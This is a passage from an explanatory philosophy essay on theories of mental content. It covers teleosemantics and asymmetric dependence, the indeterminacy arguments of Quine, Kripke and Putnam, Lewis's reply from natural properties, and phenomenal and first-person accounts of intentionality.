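But the theory requires a probability of one, and a single bead during the learning period would have lowered it, unless we set the background conditions to exclude beads. It is hard to justify excluding beads but not unripe berries without already assuming what the state represents. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory.

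Dretske himself raised a difficulty about some ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free sediment. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, because the magnets fail to indicate oxygen-free sediment. But perhaps their function was only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and they worked correctly. Adding a second detector, sensitive to light, would not settle what the function is, because the bacterium's inner state might then have the function of indicating either magnetic north or dim light.

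Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature has determinate representations only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Such a creature has no fixed list of nearby causes that its inner state could represent instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) objects that this seems to rule out representation in innate perceptual systems. Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement for content in general, while still holding that the kind of content that explains behaviour depends on learning.

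### A cow on a dark night

Fodor wanted to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to functions. Suppose a farmer sees a cow on a dark night and HORSE occurs in his brain. Fodor needs to explain why HORSE means horse, so that the farmer is wrong, and not "horse or cow on a dark night". Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the conditions that Fodor thought were together enough for a symbol to have a meaning. In this case they are:

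1. It is a law that horses cause occurrences of HORSE.
2. Horses have actually caused some of them.
3. If anything else causes occurrences of HORSE, its power to do so depends on the power of horses to do so, and not the other way round.
4. Something other than a horse has actually caused some of them.

The farmer has often seen horses in daylight, and HORSE occurred reliably when he did, so we can grant the first two conditions. The cow satisfies the fourth. To test the third, suppose that horses no longer caused HORSE in him. A cow in the dark would not cause it either, because it did so only by looking like a horse. Now suppose instead that cows no longer caused HORSE, perhaps because the farmer had bought a torch. Horses still would. The link with cows therefore depends on the link with horses but not the reverse, which Fodor called asymmetric dependence. Since all four conditions are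 met, HORSE means horse, and the farmer was mistaken about the cow.

Block objected that any physical symbol could have meant something else. In some possible world, trees rather than cows cause the symbol that cows cause here. So, he argued, other things' power to cause the symbol cannot depend on cows' power to cause it. Fodor replied that Block had changed two things at once, by breaking the link with cows and adding one with trees. The condition concerns what would happen if we broke only the link with cows.

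Mariano thinks this assumes that no independent links already exist, and says such links are everywhere. For example, seeing a tree with "cow" carved in its bark might lead someone to produce the word when he later remembers the tree. The written word "cowage" contains the letters "cow", and still would if cows had no effect on anyone. Examples about spelling do not obviously apply to symbols in the brain. But Mariano also points out that horses sometimes cause occurrences of COW, so Fodor has to explain what makes a particular brain event an occurrence of HORSE and not of COW, without saying that it is the one that means horse.

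I think a deeper worry is what explains the dependence. The obvious explanation of why the cow caused HORSE is that HORSE already meant horse and the farmer mistook the cow for a horse. Fodor can reply that he states his conditions without mentioning meaning, which is all he needs for a naturalistic sufficient condition. Even so, we might want to know what produced the dependence, and theories based on natural selection can explain more about that.

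### Producers and consumers

Neander defined the proper function of an organism's part as what parts of that type did to contribute to the fitness of the organism's ancestors, which caused natural selection to favour the genes responsible. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if injury has stopped it from doing so. A functional role, by contrast, usually covers only what a state is actually disposed to do. Millikan and others also allow functions to come from selection by learning or by the spread of cultural practices.

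For Millikan, a representation always stands between a producer, which generates it, and a consumer, which responds to it. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and beavers nearby dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger. So a splash at a given place and time represents danger at that place and time, and misrepresents if there is none.

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar account of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up for another and look down for a third. The first call represents leopards, the second eagles and the third snakes, because those are the circumstances in which the responses would help a monkey survive.

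Signals can have more structure than this. When a honey bee dances, the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. A single rule maps the whole range of dances to locations, so a dance can represent a place no bee has visited before.

Unlike Dretske, Millikan does not require the signal to have been perfectly reliable. A beaver's splash can mean danger even if most splashes are set off by floating branches, as long as the response helped in real danger often enough for selection to favour it.

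Neander looks instead at the producer. On her account, natural selection favoured perceptual systems for responding to particular causes, and a perceptual state represents the cause its system has the function of responding to. This raises the problem of the eardrums again, since a visual system that responds to a fly must also respond to the light the fly reflects. Neander answers that selection favoured the response to light only as a means of responding to the fly, so the state represents the fly.

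### What does the frog see?

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. For Millikan, the frog's visual system produces the signal and its prey-catching system consumes it. Selection favoured the prey-catching system because it fed frogs, so the signal represents that there is frog food at a certain place and time. For Neander, the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because frogs' eyes cannot detect whether a thing is nutritious and so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to nutritiousness.

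Dretske's example was bacteria, but if we apply his 1986 requirement to a frog that has one fixed way of detecting prey and cannot learn others, the frog's signal would have no determinate content. Fodor's conditions seem to support Neander's answer, because if flies were large and white they would no longer cause the signal, but pellets still would.

| Theory | What the frog's signal represents | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? | What counts as an error |
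|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing determinate, if the frog cannot learn new ways to detect prey | No definite answer | A state fails to indicate what learning gave it the function of indicating |
| Fodor | Probably a small, dark, moving thing | No | Something else causes the signal, and its power to do so depends on the power of small, dark, moving things |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | The signal occurs and there is no food |
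| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No | The signal occurs in response to something of another kind |

Neander's frogs can still make mistakes. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Fodor's conditions may have the less welcome result that the frog's signal represents a pattern on its retina. Small, dark things cause the signal only by producing this pattern. If the pattern could no longer cause the signal, neither could they, but if they stopped producing the pattern, it could still cause the signal when something else produced it. Fodor could say that horses do not cause HORSE through any one pattern, because the farmer can see, hear or smell a horse, or read about one. It is harder to say this about the frog.

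The different answers in the table give rise to an objection called functional indeterminacy. Fodor asked us to suppose that, around frogs, all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Frogs would then have benefited equally from snapping at flies and from snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe the function of their visual systems either way. If the content depends on which description we choose, nobody has naturalised it.

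Even where the properties don't always occur together, selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. Suppose antelopes evolve a new form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. They can then live on higher ground, find better pasture, resist disease and have more offspring. All these effects help to spread the trait, so they all seem to be part of its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to dark specks, which helped frogs to catch them and get food.

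Millikan and Neander both escape this objection, since each has a reason for picking out one part of the chain. But their reasons lead to different contents, and each answer has its own difficulties. Paul Pietroski illustrates one of Millikan's with imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the brain state represents a place free of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a group of them to see a red flag.

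Millikan accepts the result. She says we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, since nutritiousness is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. It may be a better reason, but it does not seem to be the kimu's. On Neander's account the kimu see red, which is the more natural answer.

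Critics also say that Millikan's theory assigns contents that are too specific. Snapping at a fly did the frog's ancestors no good if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the signal represents healthy food with no crow around. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows. But if most flies are healthy, a dark speck is a fairly good sign of healthy food as well as of food, and it isn't clear why the signal should represent only one of these.

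Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog represents small, dark, moving food, while Manolo Martínez suggests that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, such as flies. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020) reports a consensus that none of the earlier solutions is convincing. Karl Bergman would accept some indeterminacy in what frogs represent, but argues that there are good reasons not to expect it in human beliefs. This seems sensible to me, because nothing a frog does requires us to distinguish the fly from the speck, whereas Maya can hear drumming, wonder whether it is really rain, and go to the window to check.

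### From signals to beliefs

Maya's belief also differs from the frog's signal because it has no fixed response. David Papineau deals with this by starting from desires. On his account, a desire's content is the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it are guaranteed to satisfy the desires behind them. If a desire for food and a certain belief lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because the trip succeeds when there is food there.

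The umbrella case is less simple, because taking an umbrella keeps Maya dry whether or not it is raining. The success of that action therefore does not show that her belief is about rain. We would also have to consider her desire not to carry things for nothing, and the other things she might do because of the belief. The trip to the fridge also depends on several beliefs, including one about where the fridge is. Papineau suggests comparing different sets of beliefs that have a member in common. Even then, true beliefs do not guarantee success, because success may depend on things the person has no beliefs about, such as the strength of gravity.

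Desires also pose a problem. If John wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, no past selection favoured that desire for its effects. Papineau could answer that John's desire combines concepts that got their contents from older desires and beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the details would still need to be worked out.

Millikan has another way of explaining how new representations get their content. Natural selection favoured the mechanisms that an octopus uses to match its skin to the seabed. When an octopus settles on a seabed unlike any that octopuses have met before, its new skin pattern has the function of hiding it there. Similarly, if selection favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, that mechanism can produce a state whose function is to recognise Maya's new neighbour. This explanation could cover many concepts of people, animals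 and substances that we learn to recognise.

Thoughts about things that do not exist are harder to explain. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* attributes to Chisholm the argument that aboutness cannot be a physical relation, because physical relations hold only between things that exist. The usual reply is that a representation such as UNICORN consists of representations of real things, such as horses and horns, but not every empty concept has obvious parts. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini proposes that brains recombine representations and track how far the result departs from their background simulation of the world. This would help explain how people can imagine something false without making a mistake.

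Other beliefs are about things that exist but could not have played a suitable part in selection. Tomorrow, for example, has never caused anyone to think about it. Quarks are everywhere, so no creature's survival ever depended on telling places with quarks from places without them. Neander limits her theory to perception and does not claim to cover such cases. No naturalistic theory yet makes clear how people think about democracy or virtue.

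The tracking programme does best with signals and perception, and it offers a plausible outline of an account of concepts that people learn by recognising things. To explain ordinary beliefs, it probably also needs to appeal to functional role, since inference connects Maya's belief about rain with much that she has never detected. Philosophers call a theory that combines tracking with inner roles a long-arm functional role theory.

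Theories that appeal to past selection also deny beliefs to a creature with no evolutionary history, such as Swampman. Bence Nanay avoids this result by defining a trait's function as what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Papineau keeps the historical account but offers it only as a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with beliefs would not refute it. Peter Schulte objects that if beliefs could exist without a history of selection, Papineau has not reduced belief to such a history.

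### Redness and wavelengths

Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, in their handbook chapter *Consciousness and Intentionality*, argue that tracking gives the wrong content even for some perceptions. When Maya looks at a tomato, she seems to represent a vivid, warm quality, which they call redness. The best candidate for what her visual state tracks is something like a disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of around 650 nanometres. The two properties seem to have different features, since redness is vivid and does not appear to be a disposition or to involve wavelengths. Things with different features cannot be identical, so the tracking theory ascribes the wrong content to her experience. They think the same problem arises for heat, sweetness and moral value.

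A tracking theorist could reply that we represent one property in two ways, as people once used two names for Venus without knowing that both referred to the same planet. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the theorist would then have to explain away each apparent difference, for example by saying that a disposition to reflect light really is vivid and warm. They see no reason to believe this except that it would save the theory.

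The reply could explain why redness doesn't seem to be a disposition, since Maya's experience may fail to reveal that redness has to do with wavelengths without representing it as unrelated to them. The reply helps much less with vividness and warmth, which do seem to be part of how the tomato looks. The theorist might say that these belong to the experience and not to the property it represents, but would then have to explain them separately.

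Fodor's theory allows a state to represent a property that nothing has ever had, but only if a law connects that property with the state. Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that any strong enough law connects redness, as they understand it, with anything in the brain.

### Does tracking put anything before the mind?

The magnets in Dretske's bacteria respond to the surroundings and guide movement, and selection favoured them for doing so. Yet few people would say the sediment is present to a bacterium in the way rain is present to Maya when she thinks about it. Tyler Burge objects that theories like Millikan's attribute representations to plants and bacteria, although doing so adds nothing to our explanation of their behaviour.

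Schulte replies that the theories can set a higher standard, such as requiring perceptual systems that keep track of an object's size or colour while its distance or the lighting changes. Marc Artiga instead defends the view that very simple organisms represent things. A higher standard would exclude the bacteria, but it would not explain why a creature that met it would have anything before its mind.

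Mendelovici and Bourget turn this into a general demand. They distinguish the "easy" problem of explaining the representations that brain scientists talk about from the "hard" problem of explaining the aboutness we notice when we think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. They say that anyone who offers tracking as an answer to the hard problem must show that it is sufficient for the aboutness we notice.

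Piccinini replied in 2023 that this is not a separate problem, because whatever explains intentionality is sufficient for it. He proposed starting with unconscious intentionality, which he thinks is very common, and bringing in consciousness only where it is needed. Mendelovici and Bourget agreed with his claim about sufficiency but answered that it does not show that tracking explains intentionality. For example, brain states might allow for misrepresentation and still lack what we notice in our own thoughts.

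Maya's standing belief gives Piccinini some support, since it is about rain even when rain is not before her mind. So not every belief requires its subject to be before the mind, unless her standing belief is about rain only because of the thoughts it would lead her to have. In that case, a theory of tracking could explain how her brain stores and uses the belief without explaining what makes it about rain.

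## Do the physical facts settle on one content rather than another?

Suppose a rabbit runs across the garden and Maya thinks there is a rabbit nearby. Causal, functional and biological theories disagree about which physical facts make her thought about a rabbit, but they agree that some do. Quine, Kripke and Putnam each gave an argument that seems to show that none do, because all the physical facts about Maya and her surroundings appear to fit more than one content equally well. It would be more disturbing if there were no answer to whether Maya is thinking about rabbits than if there were no answer to whether a frog represents flies or dark specks, which may not matter much.

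### Rabbits and their parts

Quine asked how a linguist could translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But anyone who sees a rabbit also sees an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit, so "gavagai" might mean "undetached rabbit part" instead. The speaker would say it on exactly the same occasions, and pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

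The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The encyclopedia article *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that the linguist can't ask this without first translating local words such as "same". Suppose the speaker agrees that this gavagai is "bo" that one. The speaker is right if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and "bo" means "the same as", since the ear and the foot belong to one rabbit. The speaker is also right if "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" and "bo" means "part of the same animal as". The linguist can therefore keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translation of another.

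Quine expected linguists to choose "rabbit" all the same. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he thought they follow a maxim that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts, is fairly uniform and moves as a whole against a contrasting background. But he denied that the choice has any objective basis. He held that people's speech dispositions, "known or unknown", settle whatever there is to settle about meaning, and that if they leave some cases open, "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning". These dispositions do settle some cases. If adding a certain word turns every short sentence that speakers accept into one they reject, we can translate that word as "not". Quine found no similar test for "same" or for plural endings.

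The problem also arises between speakers of the same language. Maya's friends could take her word "rabbit" to mean "undetached rabbit part" if they also reinterpreted her word "same". Causal theories do not obviously help, since a rabbit never affects her eyes unless some undetached part of it does.

### Plus and quus

Kripke found his argument in Wittgenstein's later work and published it as a book in 1982. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the central example. Suppose that Maya has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she is using "plus" as she always has, she should have answered 5, because what she has always meant is quus:

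x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Maya's past answers fit both functions. When she added 30 and 41 and got 71, for example, she also gave the correct answer for quus. She might say she was following a rule of counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too, so that counting a combined heap gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more.

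A more promising answer is that Maya was always disposed to say 125 if anyone asked her for 68 + 57. This disposition rules out quus but not every function like it. Some numbers are so long that Maya would die before she finished reading them. Let N be larger than any number she could deal with, and let quus-N be the function we get by replacing 57 with N in the definition of quus. Plus and quus-N differ only for numbers that Maya has no dispositions about, so her dispositions fit both. Pautz calls this the problem of finitude and considers it the main difficulty for physicalists here.

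The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists two further objections to explaining meaning by dispositions. The first is that people make systematic errors. If Maya often forgets to carry, and her dispositions fix what she means by "plus", then she means a function for which her wrong answers are right. The second is that meaning is normative. What Maya means by "plus" determines what she ought to answer, but her dispositions determine only what she would answer.

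### Rearranging three objects

Putnam's argument works by giving every word a new reference at once, so that the changes cancel out. Imagine a world that contains only a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and a bell called Big Ben. Felix fears Rex, and nothing else fears anything. We now replace Felix with Rex, Rex with Big Ben, and Big Ben with Felix, in the reference of every word:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Rearranged interpretation |
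|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Big Ben |
| "Big Ben" | Big Ben | Felix |
| "is a cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "is an animal" | Felix, Rex | Rex, Big Ben |
| "fears" | Felix to Rex | Rex to Big Ben |

"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" applies to Rex. "Big Ben is an animal" is still false, because "Big Ben" now refers to Felix and "is an animal" no longer applies to Felix. "Felix fears Rex" and "some animal is not a cat" also stay true.

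The same thing happens with every other sentence. Under the usual interpretation, "a is F" is true if and only if the object a refers to is one of the F-things. Under the rearranged interpretation, it is true if and only if that object's replacement is one of the replacements of the F-things. These conditions are equivalent because no two objects have the same replacement. We can arrange three objects in six ways and ten objects in 3,628,800 ways, and every arrangement makes the same sentences true.

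The interpretations can give every sentence the same truth value in every possible world, not only in the actual one. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, proves this even for a language about as complex as English. We let "is a cat" apply, in each possible world, to the replacements of whatever is a cat in that world. "Felix is a cat" is then true in exactly the worlds where Felix is a cat, even though "Felix" refers to Rex.

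Williams divides arguments of this kind into two premises. The first is that an interpretation only has to give the right results for whole sentences, and the second is that many interpretations do so. The second can be proved, so anyone who thinks that "Felix" refers to Felix has to reject the first. Button writes in *The Model-Theoretic Argument* that Putnam did not accept the radical indeterminacy himself, but used the threat of it to argue against a form of realism.

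The permutation argument does not change the truth conditions of Maya's whole thoughts. The rabbit example largely preserves them too, since there is a rabbit nearby whenever there is an undetached rabbit part nearby. If a belief's content is just its truth conditions, her belief could have a determinate content even though its parts do not. But Kripke's argument threatens the truth conditions as well, because Maya's belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 is true if she means plus and false if she means quus.

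### Unknown, indeterminate or non-physical?

If the physical evidence fits several contents, one might conclude only that we cannot know which one Maya's thought has. This would not count against supervenience in general, because the physical facts might fix the content even if nobody can tell how. But if even Chalmers's perfect reasoner could not work out the content from the physical facts, that would count against logical supervenience.

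But Quine and Kripke's sceptic are not concerned with ignorance. Quine's appeal to unknown dispositions already allows for facts that nobody has discovered. The sceptic claims that no fact makes it true that Maya means plus. If the sceptic is right, Maya's thought has no determinate content. This is also compatible with supervenience, because a physical duplicate's thought would be indeterminate in the same way.

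It is also possible that something non-physical fixes the content. This counts against supervenience only if the non-physical thing could differ while the physical facts stayed the same. Necessitation dualists deny that it could. If a law of nature were all that connected the non-physical thing to the physical facts, belief would supervene naturally but not logically.

### Adding without limits

Maya could never read a number with a trillion trillion digits, but perhaps she could if she had unlimited time and memory and never lost concentration. One proposal is that she means plus because she would always give the sum under these ideal conditions. Kripke objected that we have no idea what a person with an enormously enlarged brain would say, and that she might go mad. We could stipulate that she would carry on doing what she had always meant to do, but then she would give the sum only if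 she had meant plus, which is what we were trying to explain.

Fodor answered that scientists idealise all the time. Nobody knows everything that would happen if gas molecules took up no space, but that doesn't undermine the ideal gas law. This is a fair reply to the complaint about enlarged brains, but we still need a physical reason to treat Maya's lack of memory as an interference with her adding. Her method may provide one. She works column by column, using the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and this procedure would give the sum for numbers of any length.

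But the sceptic can describe the same brain as following a procedure that gives the answer 5 beyond N, a point Maya happens never to reach. Both descriptions fit everything her brain does. We would naturally choose the simpler one, but a physicalist has to explain why being simpler makes it correct.

### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, offers an explanation. He first shows that the problem arises for his own theory of interpretation if we ask only that Maya's beliefs and desires fit her behaviour. Consider two possible worlds in which she has exactly the same evidence and does exactly the same things. In World 1 the people she never meets live well, and in World 2 they are in agony. Here are two interpretations of her, with made-up numbers:

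| Interpretation | Probability of World 1 | Value of World 1 | Probability of World 2 | Value of World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.09 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| Perverse | 0.01 | −10 | 0.09 | 10 |

On either interpretation, the two worlds have a combined probability of 0.1 and contribute 0.8 to expected utility, since 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.01 × (−10) + 0.09 × 10 = 0.8. Nothing Maya sees or does could distinguish the two worlds, so both interpretations make the same choices rational. But on the perverse interpretation, she thinks World 2 is more likely than World 1 and also prefers it.

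Lewis's remedy is to add a requirement about the contents themselves. He thinks some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them are objectively more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being green with being "grue", which means either green and observed before a certain time or blue and not observed before it. Other things being equal, the better interpretation of a thinker ascribes more natural contents, which Lewis calls more eligible.

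The sceptic had pointed out that nothing in Maya's past favours plus over quus. On Lewis's view, if nothing about Maya favours either function, she means addition, because "quaddition", his name for a function like quus, is "worse by a disjunction" and so less eligible. She could mean quaddition, but she would have to do something to bring this about, such as deciding to quadd from tomorrow.

Putnam thought that any such requirement would be just more theory. If we say that our words refer to natural things, we add a sentence to our theory, and we can reinterpret "natural" so that this sentence comes out true as well. Lewis (1984) replies in *Putnam's Paradox* that a correct interpretation must actually assign natural things to our words, not just make true the sentence that says it does. He seems to be right. A dog and a bell have little in common, so an interpretation on which "is an animal"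 applies to Rex and Big Ben does badly by Lewis's standard, whatever we take "natural" to mean.

It is less clear that the requirement gives the right answers in general. According to Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and another property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to them. The chain for being a cat would be very long. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that Lewis's proposal has severe limitations. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* replies that the theory, correctly interpreted, withstands Williams's challenges. Lewis concedes that undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less eligible than rabbits, if at all, so his reply works much better against the quus interpretation than against Quine's rabbit example.

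### How much indeterminacy is acceptable?

Lewis did not think a sensible realist should demand perfect determinacy. Williams distinguishes moderate indeterminacy from extreme indeterminacy. There may be no fact about exactly which mass of rock "Kilimanjaro" refers to, since we could draw the mountain's edge in many slightly different places. This indeterminacy is moderate because all the candidates are mountain-like and in the same part of Africa. The permutation argument threatens to show that reference is extremely indeterminate, so that Sydney is as good a candidate as any English city for what "London" refers to.

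Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, attributes to Davidson the view that there is no fact about what our words refer to. Davidson thought of reference as a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences, so if two schemes of reference give the same truth conditions, no further fact makes one correct rather than the other.

Soames points out that if Quine's doctrines are correct, we cannot accept as true even a belief such as that Soames's son used to refer to his pet rabbit Bigwig. Williams identifies a less obvious problem, which concerns reasoning. Suppose Maya thinks that Felix is asleep and that Felix is a cat, and infers that some cat is asleep. Her inference is good only if "Felix" refers to the same thing both times. But Williams extends the permutation argument to interpretations on which words change their reference from one moment to the next. If nothing counts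 against these interpretations, it is not determinate that Maya's words keep the same reference while she reasons, and she can no longer rely on an argument's validity on paper to decide whether to trust her own inference.

Moderate indeterminacy might be an acceptable answer to Quine. Maya would have the same expectations and make the same plans whether she was thinking of rabbits or of their undetached parts. It is a much worse answer to Kripke, even if we consider just those functions that differ from plus only for numbers too large for anyone to add. Every number plus 1 is greater than the number itself, but N quus-N 1 is 5, which is less than N. If there were no fact about whether Maya meant plus or quus-N, this simple law of arithmetic would be neither determinately true nor determinately false when she stated it.

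### The appeal to experience

George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson think that there is a determinate fact about what Maya means, and that her experience provides it. Pautz sets out their argument in steps, which are roughly these:

1. There generally are determinate facts about what we believe and mean.
2. The physical facts do not fix them.
3. If the physical facts do not, only the experience of thinking could.
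4. So the experience of thinking fixes what we believe and mean.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) supports the second step with the example of a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth but still cannot tell whether we represent rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Graham, Horgan and Tienson support the final claim by saying that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". On their view, thinking involves an experience of its own, beyond any accompanying images or inner speech.

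Pautz questions each premise. Some physicalist might already have answered Quine and Kripke. Graham, Horgan and Tienson do not show that every such answer fails. Sensory experience, together with functional role, might settle content without any special experience of thinking. Horgan and Graham say it is just obvious that content is determinate. But they must allow that people otherwise like us who lacked the special experience would find it equally obvious, and on their theory these people would be wrong.

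Pautz's most serious charge is that the argument leads to dualism. The argument concludes that experience fixes content. If the physical facts also fixed experience, they would fix content too, because supervenience is transitive. But the argument's second step is that the physical facts do not fix content. So they do not fix experience either, and there could be zombies. Graham, Horgan and Tienson concede that their position might amount to dualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the theory that content comes from experience does not by itself imply dualism. Dualism follows only if we add that the physical facts do not fix content.

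This would be no objection for Chalmers, who is already a dualist about experience. Others might weaken the second step and say only that we cannot see how the physical facts fix content. The argument then no longer implies dualism, but it also no longer shows that experience is needed to fix content. If one physicalist may say that the brain somehow fixes the experience of meaning plus, another may say that it somehow fixes the meaning directly.

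Pautz presents the same point as a dilemma. Some philosophers hope to give a naturalistic account of experience, an option Kriegel lists in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*. But if the experience of meaning plus is a certain functional or tracking property, we have to explain why that property goes with plus rather than quus, which is the original problem. If the experience is not a physical property, we need basic principles connecting brain states with experiences, including one that gives Maya's brain state a plus-experience rather than a quus-experience. Pautz objects to positing so many unexplained principles, though he admits that this is not a knockdown argument.

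Pautz also tests the claim that experience fixes content on a man called Elmer, who looks at a rabbit and says "There's a rabbit". Pautz supposes that Elmer's experience of thinking about rabbits changes places with his experience of thinking about undetached rabbit parts, while his sensations, images, words and behaviour stay the same. Elmer still attends to the whole rabbit and insists that he doesn't just mean a part of it. The claim implies that he is thinking about a part, which Pautz finds absurd. Defenders can reply that such a swap is impossible, but they say that the experience of thinking is distinct from sensations, images, words and behaviour, so they need to explain why it could not change independently.

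Kripke had himself considered the appeal to experience. Suppose that Maya has a slight headache whenever she thinks of the "+" sign. She cannot work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5, and the sceptic can say that it is the feeling that goes with quus. An image of two heaps of marbles would not settle the answer either, since she could apply it according to either function. Any experience of this kind needs an interpretation, and the sceptic can always supply a deviant one.

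Defenders such as Galen Strawson reply that the experience of thinking, unlike a headache, is already an experience of meaning plus, so Maya has nothing to interpret. Kripke's example does not refute this. But asked how an experience in a finite mind can select plus from infinitely many functions that differ only beyond N, Strawson answers, "It just can." In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, White writes that claims that experience resolves indeterminacy are largely programmatic so far, and tries to do better for perception, where attention and the grouping of what we see can affect what an experience represents. It is hard to see how attention or grouping could distinguish plus from quus-N.

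## What does the first-person view of thought add?

Maya does not have to watch herself doing sums to find out that she is thinking about addition, whereas her neighbour would have to watch her or ask. It seems to Maya that there is a fact about what she is thinking and that she knows it without looking for evidence, though a sceptic may deny that there is any such fact.

Georgalis notes in *First-Person Intentionality* that this seems to conflict with another fact. People sometimes do not know what their own thoughts are about, and are no better placed than anyone else to find out. For example, in 1750 Oscar knew without investigation that he was thinking about water, but he did not know that he was thinking about H₂O, and a chemist from the future could have told him. Georgalis accepts both facts. He thinks that they appear to conflict because we use "about" for two kinds of content, and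 that we can recognise one of these only by putting ourselves in the thinker's place.

### A grandmother and a battle

Suppose someone asks Georgalis to form a mental image of his grandmother, and then asks how he knows the image is of her. He says the question makes no sense, because he formed the image in order to picture her. It may look more like your neighbour, but it is still an image of his grandmother. He might rely on resemblance to work out who is in a photograph he found in a drawer, but he doesn't need to work out whom his own image is of. The same is true of a sketch, which other people can see too. A bad sketch of his grandmother is still a sketch of her, and he knows whom he was trying to draw even if you have to guess.

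He allows for other mistakes. If the woman he calls his grandmother is an impostor, he is wrong in thinking she is related to him, but not about which woman he is picturing. And if an image drifts into his mind, he has no special authority about whom it depicts.

In another example, a lecturer draws a diagram of the battle of Borodino, with Xs for Napoleon's troops and Os for those of the Russian commander, Kutuzov. He may be wrong to think that Napoleon had too many troops in the north-east, but he cannot be wrong that his Xs stand for Napoleon's troops. He then wonders what Kutuzov would have done in Napoleon's position, and the Xs now stand for Kutuzov's troops. The diagram has not changed, and his students may not follow, but he knows at once what the Xs stand for. Georgalis thinks he knows this without having a second thought about the first one. A student does have to think about the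 lecturer's thought to find out what it is, and Georgalis suspects that philosophers who require a second thought in every case have mistaken the student's position for the lecturer's.

In both examples someone decides what a picture or symbol will stand for, which explains why he cannot be wrong about it but also limits what the examples prove. The Xs stand for Napoleon's troops because the lecturer intends them to, and his intention is already about Napoleon's troops. In *The Primacy of the Subjective*, a review of Georgalis's book, Horst finds the grandmother example decisive against the theory that images represent whatever they resemble, but not against causal or functional theories. A causal theorist could still say that Georgalis's intention is about his grandmother because of his past dealings with her.

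### Minimal and objective content

Georgalis builds on a framework of Searle's. If someone believes that sleet is falling outside, Searle distinguishes the state's representative content, which represents the sleet, from its intentional object, which is the sleet itself. Ponce de León's search for the fountain of youth had a representative content but no intentional object, because there was no fountain. Searle writes an intentional state as Ψ(R), where Ψ is a psychological mode such as believing or desiring and R is the representative content. Georgalis thinks we need two formulas in its place:

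Ψ(F(m))

Ψ(F(o))

F is what the thinker attributes to the subject of the thought. The minimal content, m, represents that subject as the thinker conceives it. The objective content, o, indicates the subject that an objective observer would ascribe. They can come apart, as two of these cases show:

| Thought | What m represents | What o indicates |
|---|---|---|
| An eighteenth-century chemist thinks that phlogiston is abundant in charcoal | Phlogiston | Nothing, because there is no phlogiston |
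| Sam sees a kumquat on the table and takes it for an orange | An orange | The kumquat |
| Someone who knows almost no physics thinks that quarks are hard to detect | Quarks, as whatever physicists mean by the word | Quarks |

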